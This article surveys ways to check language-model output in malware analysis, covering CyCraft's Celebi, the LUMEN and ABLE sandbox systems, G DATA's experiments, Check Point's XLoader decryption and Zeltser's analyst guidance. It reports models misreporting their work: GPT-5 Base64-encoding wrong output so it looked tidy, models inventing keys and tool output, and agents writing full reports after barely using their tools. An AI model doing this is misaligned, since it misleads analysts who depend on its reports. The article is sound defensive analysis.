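Reviewers and verification questions both examine text a model has already written. The Taiwanese security company CyCraft tried to catch errors earlier, by monitoring the model while it writes. Its researchers presented the system at the Black Hat USA conference in August 2025. Their abstract, which appears in Thinkst's *Pay Attention to the Clue* (2025), describes how errors snowball when a program's functions depend on one another. One wrong answer leads to more, and the analysis can end up entirely wrong.

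The system first collects clues from the decompiled code, such as calls to Windows functions and "magic constants", which are numbers that identify a known algorithm. For example, 0x6A09E667 is one of the starting values of SHA-256, a common method of computing file hashes. The system plans its analysis around these clues, then uses two signals to judge whether the model's answer is based on them.

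One signal is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability of each option, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Suppose the model is about to name an encryption method and has four candidates. If it gives one 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. If it gives each 25%, the entropy is 2 bits. In the second case the choice is close to a guess, but the finished sentence may sound as confident as in the first.

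The other signal is attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text influences the next token. If the model gives a lot of weight to the constant when it writes "SHA-256", the answer probably draws on a real clue. But the model may be building on an earlier mistake if most of the weight is on its own guess about another function.

Conference Intel's *Clue-Driven Reverse Engineering by LLM in Real-World Malware Analysis* (2025), an unsigned summary of the talk, calls the system Celebi. According to the summary, CyCraft applied it to malware from the hacking group APT41 with more than 800 unnamed functions, and it did better for the number of tokens it used than methods that start with the smallest functions and work upwards. CyCraft's abstract mentions significant gains in accuracy and stability but gives no figures, so the number of errors the two signals catch is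 unknown.

Entropy and attention can both mislead. Entropy is low when a model is confident in a wrong answer, and it can rise without any error when either of two words, such as "encrypts" and "encodes", would do. Attention shows which parts of the input the model focused on, but not whether it interpreted them correctly. When Project Ire mistook two ordinary interrupts for anti-debugging, its attention could have been on the right instructions.

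Such monitoring could still need little extra computation, because the model already calculates the probabilities and attention weights. The obstacle is that commercial providers generally don't expose attention weights, though a team can read them in a model it runs on its own machines, such as the DeepSeek model in Malaika. Analysts who use Claude Code or Codex with a hosted model would have to rely on checks of the finished text. CyCraft warns in its abstract that such checks can take analysts longer than doing the analysis themselves, though the abstract gives no measurements.

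## LUMEN: running the sample to test what the model says

A reviewer agent can misread code in the same way as the agent it reviews. Running the program gives evidence that doesn't depend on either agent's reading, but only if the program does something, and much malware does nothing harmful in a sandbox. LUMEN, a 2026 system from Georgia Tech and the University of Maryland, prompts a language model to identify the instruction that is preventing the harmful behaviour. It then changes the conditions and runs the sample again to see whether new behaviour appears.

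### The branch that keeps malware quiet

*LUMEN* (Valakuzhy, Yong Wong and colleagues) traces hidden behaviour to a mismatch between the machine the malware requires and the one the analyst provides. The malware requests information from Windows, compares the result with a required value, and reaches a branch instruction. One side of the branch leads to the harmful code and the other to an exit or harmless code. The paper calls this branch the decision point.

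The mismatch often occurs without any deliberate attempt to evade analysis. Only two of the 22 samples in the test used techniques aimed at analysis systems. Twelve needed command-line arguments, which are words typed after a program's name to start it in a particular way. Four looked for a certain kind of target, three lacked a file or other resource, and a bug in the sandbox stopped the last one.

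One example in the paper is a kill switch. The program tries to open a web address, and if the attempt succeeds, it skips a function. An analyst reading the sandbox log would see a single web request and no sign of what the skipped function does.

LUMEN first runs the sample normally in CAPE, a free and widely used sandbox. It records the program's calls to Windows, their results, and which instructions ran. It then merges this record with the disassembly from IDA Pro, so each line of code shows whether it ran and what Windows returned. LUMEN drops every function that has no candidate decision point, which is a branch that ran but has a side the program never took. This shortens the text considerably.

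The model replies with the address of each suspected decision point, a summary, its reasoning and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Software compares these answers with the record. If the model gives the address of the comparison just before a branch, as models often do, the software changes it to the address of the branch. It discards any answer that still doesn't match a conditional branch that ran. This is stricter than checking that a cited address exists, but it doesn't show whether the branch has anything to do with the hidden behaviour.

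LUMEN reruns the sample. The model chooses one of four methods: preparing the machine with a setup script, supplying command-line arguments, making the program take the other side of the branch, or writing instructions for a person. LUMEN carries out the first three automatically.

### Eighty-three answers about Plead

Valakuzhy and colleagues first tried the task without LUMEN on a sample of Plead, malware that the security company ESET had already analysed. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 the disassembly and the sandbox record as separate blocks of text, split over several requests because the disassembly was too long for one. The model returned 83 answers, and none was the decision point. Many pointed to instructions that weren't branches or had never run.

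With LUMEN, the same model returned one answer, which was correct. LUMEN then supplied the command-line arguments that Plead required, and CAPE reported high-severity behaviour where it had previously reported none. This included stealing web session cookies, which can let an attacker into an account without the password. The cost of finding the branch fell from over $8 to just under $0.20.

The correct branch was not among the 83 answers, so no filter could have selected it. The merged text led to the correct branch.

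### What the filter adds

To separate the two effects, Valakuzhy and colleagues scored each model with and without the filter. They used mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which rewards a model for putting the correct answer near the top of its list:

MRR = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (1 ÷ rank of the correct answer)

N is the number of samples, and a sample counts as zero if the correct answer is missing. Suppose a model ranks the correct branch first for one sample and fourth for another, and omits it for a third sample. Its MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.42. The paper converts an MRR of 0.42 into an average rank of 2.4, but the same score can come from a first place, a fourth place and a complete miss.

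| Model | Separate tool outputs | Merged text, no filter | Merged text and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

The filter more than tripled the score of GLM 4.5 Air but did nothing for the two strongest models. Valakuzhy and colleagues suspect that those two follow prompts better, so they seldom pick an instruction that breaks the rules. When they are wrong, they presumably pick a real branch that ran but isn't the one hiding the behaviour, which the filter wouldn't reject. All five models date from 2025, and current ones may gain even less. But the filter needs no further model call, so there is little reason to leave it out.

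Every model did better with the merged text, much as Malaika improved more from better evidence than from its Reviewer. The merged text also cut the cost of Gemini 2.5 Pro from $2.23 to $0.17 per sample. But for two samples, it made Claude Sonnet 4 more confident about incorrect branches, and the model left out the correct one, which it had listed near the bottom when it worked from the separate outputs.

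### New behaviour in 15 of 22 samples

Valakuzhy and colleagues deliberately chose the 22 samples to be hard. They began with malware that security companies had described in public reports and removed every sample that showed severe behaviour in CAPE or in VMRay, a commercial sandbox. They then took one sample from each remaining family and reverse-engineered it by hand to find the true decision point.

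Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 then each proposed one way to activate each sample. Together they exposed new high-severity behaviour in 15 of the 22 (68%), while the best single model did so in 11. Four of the 15 needed a person to follow written instructions, which the paper's first author did. With the proposals, JuanLesPIN, an analysis tool built to defeat evasion, recorded over four times as many calls with effects outside the program.

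"New high-severity behaviour" covers a wide range of results. The rerun of the ransomware family Cerber exposed ten ATT&CK techniques, including file encryption. For five other samples, including the disk wiper Shamoon, the only technique listed was setting the program to start when the user logs on. Shamoon's rerun supports the model's claim that this branch was suppressing something, but it did not show disk wiping, so a report would need other evidence to claim that.

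The test also included no harmless programs. It therefore can't show how often a changed run would make an innocent program look malicious.

Indigodrop, one of the seven failures, made several checks in a row, each requiring a different change to the sandbox, and LUMEN's changes got it past only one. Others needed missing files or servers that no longer responded, which LUMEN can't recreate. An analyst investigating a break-in may have what the sandbox lacks, such as the missing file or a recording of the network traffic. For the ArtfulPie sample, LUMEN's instructions identified a single missing file. The researchers obtained it, put it in the sandbox and saw the malicious behaviour.

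Retrying may help get past successive checks. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) describes ABLE, in which a model proposes a way past a suspected check and CAPE tries it. If the sample crashes or shows no new behaviour, the model receives the log and proposes something else. In a test on 334 Windows samples, ABLE exposed new behaviour in 186 at the first attempt and in 264 (79%) after up to two retries.

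Malware can behave differently from one run to the next, so ABLE first runs each sample unchanged at least four times and keeps the run with the most behaviours as its baseline. An attempt succeeds only if the change took effect, the run didn't crash and CAPE reported something absent from that baseline. The baseline is a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough to rule out chance results. The 79% combines results from four models with four prompts each, and the best single combination reached only 27.5%. The experiment took 13,778 sandbox runs, or about 41 per sample. If one run in 100 showed something new by chance, a rate chosen only for illustration, 40 runs would produce at least one such result for about a third of samples.

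### Why seeing nothing proves little

Seeing a program encrypt files confirms the claim that it can. If it doesn't encrypt any when the analyst runs it, the claim may be false, or the program may have been waiting for an argument, a file, a server or a later date.

Suppose a report contains 100 claims about behaviour, each 80% likely to be true, and the sandbox reveals a true behaviour half the time. Of the 80 true claims, the run confirms 40. That leaves 60 claims with no sign of the behaviour, of which 40 are true and 20 false. Seeing nothing has lowered the probability of each remaining claim from 80% to 67%:

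(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.67

Seeing the behaviour in the sandbox is much stronger evidence. Even if the sandbox wrongly reported the behaviour for one of the 20 false claims, 40 of its 41 sightings (98%) would be correct.

A run that shows nothing is informative only when the sandbox rarely misses. If the sandbox revealed 95% of true behaviours, seeing nothing would lower the probability to 17%. Repeating the same run is no substitute, because malware that needs an argument will show nothing every time. If a second run under different conditions had an independent 50% chance of revealing the behaviour, seeing nothing again would lower the probability to 50%.

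*A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018) shows that programs can be inactive in a sandbox for different reasons. The study examined the Windows programs that a security company received on one day in November 2015. Setting aside files with practically no code left 9,110 unexplained programs that had shown no activity in either of two sandboxes. Analysts checked 349 of these and judged 34% malicious. About 36% had failed to run properly, and 18% needed a user to do something.

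A short time limit may stop a sample before it shows its malicious behaviour, as Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues point out in *Does Every Second Count?*. LUMEN allowed five minutes, and 95% of its runs ended within two. But one of its samples, Deathransom, repeated the same pointless calls to use up the sandbox's time.

Results from a sandbox may not carry over to other machines. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024), a detector trained on sandbox recordings caught 63.2% of malware in sandboxes but 16.7% on users' machines, even after the researchers adjusted for the different mix of files. They attribute part of the gap to programs behaving differently in the two settings.

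A report should therefore distinguish a run that showed nothing from a run that didn't work. Choi has separate labels for successful observation, failed execution, timeout and missing instruments, and tells the model that missing evidence can't support a claim that a behaviour is absent. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) takes a similar approach to malicious "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. It applies fixed rules to the recorded events and confirms a finding only if the suspicious operation ran and had the predicted effect. If the run timed out or never reached the code, the finding is inconclusive and the skill does not count as harmless.

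If a malware sample produces no network traffic in a five-minute run without arguments, an analyst can report that result, but the run doesn't show that the program never uses the network.

### What a forced branch proves

When LUMEN forces a branch, the sandbox makes the program take the path it would otherwise have skipped. If the program then encrypts files, it contains working code for doing so. The run doesn't show that the program would ever reach that code without being forced, since the malware's author may have switched the feature off, or the check may depend on a value that never occurs.

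This treatment can also make a harmless program look malicious. Suppose a disk utility erases a drive only after the user types "yes". If the sandbox skips that confirmation, the utility will erase the drive, and a report that doesn't mention the skipped step would make the utility sound like malware.

Forcing can hide behaviour too. A program may avoid a branch because it can't find a file it needs. If the sandbox forces that branch, the program will try to use the missing file anyway and may crash before it does anything of interest. Valakuzhy and colleagues warn that progress made by forcing can be short-lived if the root cause remains. A crash after a forced branch is therefore weak evidence for or against the original claim. Claude Sonnet 4 chose to force a branch four times, while the other two models each did so once.

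Supplying the right command-line arguments gives better evidence than forcing the program past a check, because the program's own logic then leads to the behaviour. The run shows a set of conditions under which the behaviour happens, and another analyst can repeat it. A report should state which method produced each observation, because "encrypts files when started with this argument" is a stronger claim than "encrypts files when forced past this check".

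### Two minutes or an hour

The best available baseline for analyst time comes from the 2015 files. Six analysts with two to six years' experience decided whether sampled files were malicious and, if so, what kind of malware. They relied mostly on antivirus results and sandbox reports and took between 30 seconds and 90 minutes per file. From the average, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues calculated that a cursory review of 24,000 files would take 900 hours, or 2.25 minutes each. They did not measure the time for files that needed deeper analysis, but assumed an hour each and called even that probably very conservative.

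These are times for reaching a verdict on a file, so they don't show how long an analyst needs to check each claim in a written report. They do suggest that a successful rerun could save time, because an analyst with a sandbox report that clearly shows what a program does may need two minutes instead of an hour.

Valakuzhy and colleagues estimate that LUMEN could save about 108 workdays on one day's intake. They start from roughly 2,000 files a day that need deep analysis, mostly because they showed no malicious behaviour, and assume that LUMEN would activate half of them without human help. A simple version of the sum gives a similar answer:

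1,000 files × 57.75 minutes saved = 963 hours, or about 120 eight-hour days

Their lower figure presumably allows for files that would still need the full hour.

The estimate's weakest assumption is that LUMEN would activate half the files. That rate comes from 11 of 22 samples, all known malware with documented hidden behaviour. Many silent files in a company's daily intake are harmless or damaged, so they have no hidden behaviour for LUMEN to expose. The estimate also relies on the assumed hour and on figures from one unusually busy day more than a decade ago. It is more useful as an indication of how much time silent samples take than as a forecast of how much LUMEN would save.

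Before building LUMEN, the researchers interviewed five malware analysts, each with more than ten years' experience. All five said uncovering hidden behaviour took a lot of time. They disagreed about the ideal tool, with some wanting a clearer explanation of why the malware stayed dormant and others wanting a sandbox that would configure itself. But they consistently said they would need output they could easily check against tools they already trusted. Analysts can open LUMEN's addresses in IDA Pro, and its reruns produce ordinary CAPE reports.

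Eight senior analysts later assessed an early prototype built on GPT-4o. In eight of 15 assessments, they rated at least one part of its output "very helpful". They were predicting how much effort it would save, and nobody timed them using it.

### Four silent rules at LimaCharlie

A live run can also test the detection rules that defenders build from a report. *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2* (Luft, 2026) describes such a test at LimaCharlie, which sells security monitoring tools. Luft co-founded the company, the article promotes its product, and the test covered only one sample, but it is still useful because he lists what went wrong.

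Claude analysed a Windows sample without running it and wrote eight rules. It then built an isolated Windows server in Microsoft's cloud, installed LimaCharlie's monitoring software and ran the malware. Four of the rules fired and four did not.

| What the silent rule looked for | Why it didn't fire |
|---|---|
| PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, opening a web address | The address was inside the script file, but the rule searched the command that started it |
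| A suspicious program starting MSBuild, a Microsoft developer tool | The rule ignored everything in the Windows folder, and the malware was running from a subfolder of it |
| Contact with a particular domain | The server had no default browser, so the script couldn't open the page |
| A name left by the tool that packed the malware | The rule searched for text in a field that this type of record doesn't have |

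None of these failures shows that the analysis of the malware was wrong. The script did contain the web address, for example, and the packing tool's name did appear in the records, but in another field. A rule fires only if the finding is true, the behaviour occurs during that run, the monitoring software records it, and the rule describes the record correctly. An analyst who deleted all four findings would have discarded good information because three rules were faulty and a browser was missing.

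The test itself may have contributed to the MSBuild failure. The malware was running from a folder called "mwrun" inside Windows' temporary folder, which Claude apparently created to hold the sample, judging by its name. On a victim's computer, the malware might have run from somewhere the original rule covered.

Claude corrected the three faulty rules, restored the server to its clean state and ran the malware again. Luft reports that all eight rules then passed, but the lookup for the domain rule had to come from a manual command because the server still had no browser. That pass shows the rule works, but not that the malware contacts the domain. The second run used the same sample that had guided the corrections, and Luft leaves checking for false alarms on ordinary computers as a next step. The new PowerShell rule looks for hidden scripts running from temporary or user folders, and some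 legitimate software might also run such scripts.

The cloud server cost $0.36, not counting Luft's Claude subscription, and the whole exercise took about 90 minutes while he worked on something else. He does not say how long he spent checking Claude's work. Claude also invented fields that don't exist in LimaCharlie's records. The live test could expose this error without anyone rereading the rules.

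## G DATA: repeated checking passes and scripts that can be run

An analyst at G DATA also found that running code was a better check than having the model reread its work. The model left many errors in its malware reports when told to recheck them, but a script it wrote was easy to test.

In G DATA's *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), an analyst with 11 years' experience describes starting out as a sceptic. Then someone in an online chat asked for help unpacking a sample. The analyst needed half an hour to reach the second stage and posted a hint. Ten seconds later, a much less experienced member posted an AI-written script that unpacked every stage. The analyst thought this was a good use of AI because anyone could run the script on the sample and see the result.

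### Two machines on an old laptop

The analyst built a lab in a weekend on a laptop about 12 years old. It has two virtual machines, or simulated computers. The first runs REMnux, a free version of Linux that comes with malware analysis tools, and hosts the AI programs Claude and OpenCode. The model uses this machine for static analysis. The malware runs on the second, which uses Windows 10. It connects only to an internal network, through which the model can send commands and control the debugger x64dbg.

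The REMnux machine needs internet access because the models run on their providers' servers. The REMnux documentation suggests limiting outbound traffic so that the machine can reach only the model provider.

The model reaches x64dbg, Ghidra and the Windows command line through MCP servers. Each server includes a description of how to use its tools, as Cisco Talos explains. The analyst found that good descriptions improved speed and quality, because without them the model used tokens on trial and error. Ghidra gave the same results as REMnux's own disassembly tools at much lower cost, since decompiled code is shorter. The laptop had only 16 GB of memory and couldn't run Ghidra and the Windows debugger at the same time, so the analyst had to choose one before each analysis.

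The first tests compared GPT 5.1, the cheaper GPT 5.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The analyst soon dropped the mini model and later worked only with Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

### A false domain and a hidden address

One of the easy samples was an Office document that attacks Equation Editor, an old Microsoft component for typing formulas. Opening the document triggers a bug that runs shellcode, a small piece of machine code that downloads the next stage of the malware. The attack doesn't need macros, the small programs that many malicious documents contain.

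GPT 5.1-mini classified the document as clean because it had no macros, but flagged the domain decalage.info as very suspicious. This is the website of oletools, the toolkit the model had used to examine the document. The tool prints this address above its results, and the model wrongly treated it as data from the document. GPT 5.1 later made the same mistake.

Running oletools again would not expose the error, because the banner appears every time. Searching the document itself for the domain probably would. But a rule that rejected every address missing from the file would have removed both the false domain and the most important address, which was the real web address of the next stage. The shellcode assembles that address while it runs, so the complete address doesn't appear in the file. Sonnet 4.6 searched all the extracted files for web addresses and found none.

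Sonnet 4.6 had already identified the likely exploit and located the shellcode, and it found the real address when the analyst told it to emulate that code. GPT 5.1 needed a hint about Equation Editor before it found the shellcode and ran it in Speakeasy, an emulator from Mandiant. Speakeasy imitates parts of Windows as well as the processor, so shellcode can call Windows functions and get plausible results. GPT 5.1-mini failed with both Speakeasy and Unicorn, which imitates only the processor.

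An address obtained this way is good evidence because the malware's own instructions produced it, but it doesn't show what the server would have sent back. As with a silent sandbox run, finding no address wouldn't prove there is none.

The hints also make the result less impressive than it looks, because the analyst had already solved this sample and knew there was an address to find. Someone seeing the document for the first time might have accepted the result when Sonnet's search found nothing.

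### Five passes over the same sample

To make reports more reliable, the analyst gave the model two standing instructions. The first was to list every step a reader would need to verify the findings. The second was to recheck critical data against the sample after writing the report, including IP addresses, hashes, file names, paths, registry keys and offsets. The checking passes used a lot of tokens because the model had to extract the data again. The model appended its corrections to the report, so a reader who copied an indicator from the main text could miss the correction further down.

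The analyst tried this on samples they had already written reports about, which made mistakes easy to spot. Even after five passes, errors were frequent in key points such as indicators, relationships between files, and the places where malware installs itself to survive a restart.

G DATA doesn't give the number of errors before or after the passes. But if each pass had caught half of the remaining errors, only about 3% (0.5⁵) would have been left after five. A report that began with eight false claims would usually have ended with none. Frequent errors after five passes suggest that each pass caught few of them, or that the passes kept missing the same ones. The passes could also have added new errors.

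The models' verdicts were worse. The models often misjudged how important a finding was, and they relied mainly on VirusTotal results when they could see them. This is a particular problem for G DATA's analysts, who receive samples because scanners and other automation have failed on them. Forbidding the model to base its verdict on VirusTotal helped only partly. An experienced analyst still had to ask questions and find where the reasoning had gone wrong.

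In September, G DATA's *LLMs in Security Research* (2026) acknowledged substantial progress in recent months but still advised verifying all model output before publication. It also shows how a list of verification steps can be useless. G DATA had received a file that its products did not detect, with a link to a months-old article that supposedly analysed it. The file was clean. The linked article, which may have been AI-generated, gave no file hash, so the analysts couldn't tell whether it was wrong or described a different file. It did list some browser extension IDs, but those now led to newer files.

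### Why a model repeats its own mistake

Rechecking can fail because the model repeats the reasoning that led to the error. In the banner case, it would have to check where the domain came from, because checking only whether the domain appears in the tool's output would return yes every time.

Models also seem to favour answers that resemble their own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models check answers to puzzles, maths problems and general knowledge questions. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of other model families. The better a model was at solving the problems, the more likely it was to accept its own wrong answers. This may be because strong models already check their work as they go, which leaves less for another pass to find.

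Models can also be worse at correcting errors that appear as their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. On average, 14 models were 64.5% less likely to recover when the error was in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap. These were older models without training in extended reasoning, and the errors were planted. When Tsui presented models' real mistakes to them as someone else's, the models caught only 4–11%. Presenting a malware report as a colleague's work might therefore help a little, but many mistakes would probably remain.

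Starting a new conversation is another easy remedy. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find them. A second review in the same conversation had 21% precision, against 26% for a single review, so it mostly added false complaints. A review in a new conversation scored better than the second review, but not clearly better than the single one.

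Agents that can run commands do better, but a clean result from them is still not reliable. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on computing tasks with known answers. The agents detected 61% of their incorrect solutions and repaired about half of those. When they reported an error, they were right 93% of the time, but the solutions they judged correct were right only 52% of the time. The second figure is low partly because most first attempts were wrong; the published rates imply that only about three in ten were right. If the same pattern holds for malware reports, corrections from a checking pass deserve attention, but a pass that makes none is only weak evidence that the report is correct.

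Stopping at the first clean pass would be especially risky. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a test on medical images in which six models went through five rounds of checking. Depending on the model, between 76% and 98.5% of the initially wrong answers were approved at least once. Final accuracy fell for five of the six models.

The same model can still be a useful checker if it has new evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists targeted lookups and recomputation among the reasons checking can work without a different model. G DATA's passes went back to the sample, but the model still chose what to extract and interpreted the results. A script leaves less to the model's judgement because the computer does the calculation.

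### Asking for a script

The analyst's other check was to ask for a program as well as a report. This could be an unpacker, a script that decrypts hidden data, or a configuration extractor, which pulls out the malware's settings, such as its server addresses. Running the program gives the model feedback that a written report does not, so the model can try again if the program crashes or produces nonsense.

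Scripts also help with a known weakness, reassembling indicators that take several steps. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra recovered 91% of the indicators that could be reassembled in a single step, but 19% of those that took three or more standard steps (a group of only 21). The leading models had the most trouble with values that a script built up in a loop. A computer can repeat a loop thousands of times without skipping a step, provided the model has written the loop correctly.

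The analyst recommends skimming the script before running it to make sure its result isn't faked. If the model has invented a server address and written a script that just prints it, the script will run without errors and seem to confirm the address. A real extractor has to open the sample, find the encrypted data and compute the address from it. An analyst could also run the script on an unrelated file, and if the same address appears, it didn't come from the sample.

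The table shows what an honest, working extractor can establish.

| Claim in the report | Does the script's output confirm it? |
|---|---|
| The file contains a hidden second program | Yes, if the output is a valid program |
| The encrypted data is at this location | Yes |
| The malware uses this key and encryption method | Yes, if the decrypted data makes sense |
| The settings contain this server address | Yes |
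| The malware contacts this address | No, it may be a decoy or left over from an older version |
| The file is malicious | No, legitimate software may also be packed or encrypt its settings |
| A particular group wrote it, for a particular purpose | No |

Even after five passes, G DATA's reports often had details wrong, including indicators and the relationships between files. Confirming a server address therefore still saves work, and a working unpacker shows how two files are related because it extracts one from the other.

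### XLoader: checking a decryptor in a debugger

Check Point Research, part of the Israeli security company Check Point, used a similar approach on a much harder sample. In *Beating XLoader at Speed*, Bukhteyev (2025) describes analysing XLoader 8.0, a program that steals information. XLoader decrypts many of its functions just before they run and re-encrypts them afterwards, so even a copy of its memory is mostly unreadable.

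Bukhteyev exported the code from IDA Pro and uploaded it with the sample to ChatGPT, where GPT-5 could write and run Python scripts. He also connected the model to x64dbg so it could read values from the running malware.

The first task was to unpack the main program. GPT-5 found that XLoader encrypted it twice with the RC4 cipher, using a different key each time. The model then set breakpoints in the debugger and captured both keys and a short piece of decrypted code. Next, it had to work out from the file alone how the malware calculates the keys, and write a script that decrypts the program without running it. Bukhteyev told the model to check its work against the captured keys and code.

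This is a strong check because the debugger shows the keys the malware actually used, while the script calculates them separately from the file. If the model had got the calculation wrong, its keys would almost certainly not have matched.

The hidden strings had a simpler test, which was whether they came out readable. With the wrong key, each byte is effectively random and has a 95 in 256 chance of being a printable character. The chance that ten in a row are all printable is:

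(95 ÷ 256)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005, or about 1 in 20,000

GPT-5 once got around this test. It had extracted a key incorrectly, which garbled its output, and it then encoded that output in Base64, which turns any data into ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. The result looked tidier but was still wrong. Bukhteyev banned such cosmetic changes and required the model to find the underlying error. The model also sometimes invented keys that the malware calculates only while running, so he required it to quote the code behind every specific number and mark anything else as unproven.

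| Task | Time | Help from the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacking the main program | 39 minutes | Adapting the script to other XLoader versions |
| Identifying disguised calls to Windows | 55 minutes | Testing the scripts in IDA Pro and returning errors, over ten rounds |
| Decrypting 175 strings | 20 minutes | Almost none, as the first script worked |
| Decrypting server domains | 48 minutes | Finding two values the model couldn't locate |

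These tasks add up to about 2 hours 42 minutes. The total excludes the hardest stage, decrypting 101 individual functions, which took so much manual correction that Bukhteyev couldn't measure how long it took. He estimates that work which once took days now takes hours.

The function stage also shows that a working script can be incomplete. GPT-5 identified 90 encrypted functions of one type, and after manual fixes the script decrypted 77. Other functions used two further encryption schemes, which the first script's correct output would not have revealed. The model found the first of these schemes only after Bukhteyev pointed out that some functions lacked a normal opening sequence.

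Even correct output can mislead a defender. XLoader hides its real servers among dozens of decoys, and Bukhteyev's list of the first 16 domains is decrypted correctly but doesn't mark which are which. One of them is avvo.com, a US lawyer directory and presumably a decoy. Blocking every domain on the list would cut off a legitimate site.

### Six hours or ninety minutes

G DATA's comparison of working times comes from a sample that had taken the analyst about six hours by hand. The work included writing a decryption script that also handled similar samples. GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced a working script in 30 minutes, but only for that one sample. The analyst allowed another hour to verify the output and make the script work more generally:

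6 hours − (0.5 + 1) hours = 4.5 hours saved, or 75%

If the analyst can do other work while the model runs, the task takes one hour of their time. G DATA puts the cost of a typical analysis at €5–20 with per-token pricing, which would be roughly €1.10 to €4.40 for each hour saved. A subscription is usually cheaper for regular use. The time saving would disappear if checking and improving the script took five and a half hours.

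This is one analyst's experience with one sample, and the hour allowed for checking was not measured. The analyst also knew the right answer in advance, which makes errors quicker to find. Making a script work on other samples can take much longer, as it did with XLoader.

The saving may be larger for programs that are too big to read in full. One sample that the analyst had studied closely a year earlier contained about ten thousand files. The analyst had missed a leftover path in one of them that included the developers' project name, but the model found it.

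## Analyst approval: what a person must confirm before acting

After a script recovers a server address from a sample, a person must still decide whether to block it. *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (Zeltser, 2026) describes how an analyst and an agent should share the work leading to such decisions. Lenny Zeltser created REMnux, the Linux system that G DATA's analyst used, and co-wrote a malware course for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff.

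Zeltser's one-page guide covers two ways of working. In agent-led work, the agent plans the investigation, runs the tools and interprets their output. In analyst-led work, the analyst makes the plan and shares the other tasks with the agent. Either way, the analyst verifies the findings and is responsible for the conclusions. Zeltser tells analysts to expect some plausible but wrong conclusions, especially in agent-led work. Agent-led work also leaves the analyst with less first-hand knowledge of the sample, so checking may take longer.

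The agent needs some approvals before it has any findings. It should ask the analyst before it uploads a file, installs a tool or runs the sample. For example, uploading a file to a public scanning service can expose confidential data, and correcting the report later won't undo the exposure.

### From a string to a blocked domain

Zeltser distinguishes three kinds of evidence for a claim: a string in the file, code capable of the behaviour, and an observation of the sample doing it. Suppose an agent reports, "The program sends saved passwords to stats.example.net," and recommends blocking the domain. The analyst can check for each kind of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

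| Evidence | What the analyst finds | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| String | The domain appears in the file | The file contains the domain |
| Capable code | The program reads saved passwords and puts them in a request to the domain | The program can send passwords there |
| Observed behaviour | A password from the sandbox appears in traffic to the domain | The program sent a password there during this run |

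The analyst should check that the string came from the sample and not from a tool's banner or help text. GPT 5.1-mini failed this check when it flagged the website of its own analysis tool. The analyst also has to follow the passwords through the code, from the function that reads them to the one that contacts the domain. For the observation, the analyst can save a made-up password in the sandbox's browser and search the recorded traffic for it. If the program encrypts its traffic, the recording may show only a connection, which supports the claim that the program contacts the domain but not that it sends passwords.

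For many claims, analysts will only ever be able to confirm that the code is capable of the behavior, because the server is offline or the malware stays inactive in the sandbox. They may still act on such a claim, but the report should then use "can send" instead of "sends".

Even a clear observation that a program contacts a domain doesn't settle whether to block the domain, because the attacker may not control it. XLoader's list of decoys, for example, included a US lawyer directory. Blocking can also make things worse. If a defender blocked the address used by the kill switch in the LUMEN study, the program could run the code that the switch was stopping.

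Zeltser asks what the analyst should verify before blocking a domain, but leaves the answer to the analyst. A sensible minimum would be to find out who controls the domain and whether the organisation's own software uses it. The analyst could also rerun the sample with the domain unreachable to see what changes.

### Rules that are easy to overlook

Zeltser advises analysts to ask for the tool output behind each finding, then confirm that it appears in the agent's log. A model can invent tool output as easily as it can invent a claim.

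Doria, De Rosa and colleagues recorded an extreme version of this problem in *Humans vs. Machines* (2026). They had nine models reverse-engineer two small programs through IDA Pro, five times each. Seventeen of the 90 runs scored zero for understanding, and in 12 of those the agent made no more than two useful tool calls. The agents typically wrote a full report anyway. This happened only with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The reports alone might not have revealed the problem, but a glance at the log would have. The log needs to be the software's own record of each call, because an agent's summary of its work could contain the same fabrications as its report.

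Before accepting a finding such as "no network activity", the analyst should check that the tool didn't fail or time out. Zeltser also recommends confirming that the agent covered every item on its list. If it examined 25 of 40 functions, then "no persistence mechanism found" applies only to those 25. Samples may contain text aimed at the model, so a person must review any refusal or interrupted run, and neither should be treated as a sign that the sample is benign.

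When a claim proves wrong, the analyst should have the agent drop it and recheck every conclusion that relied on it. In this invented chain, each claim depends on the one before:

1. The function at 0x402100 decrypts the program's settings.
2. The settings contain the address 203.0.113.7.
3. A known malware family uses that address, so this file belongs to the family.
4. The family steals browser cookies, so this file does too.

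If the function actually unpacks an icon, the other three claims lose their support. Some may still be true, but the analyst would need new evidence to support them. Deleting only the first claim would leave three unsupported findings in a report that had apparently passed review. The false claim would also remain in the agent's conversation, where it could influence later answers. Zeltser suggests starting a new session with only the findings the agent should consider, to get a fresh view.

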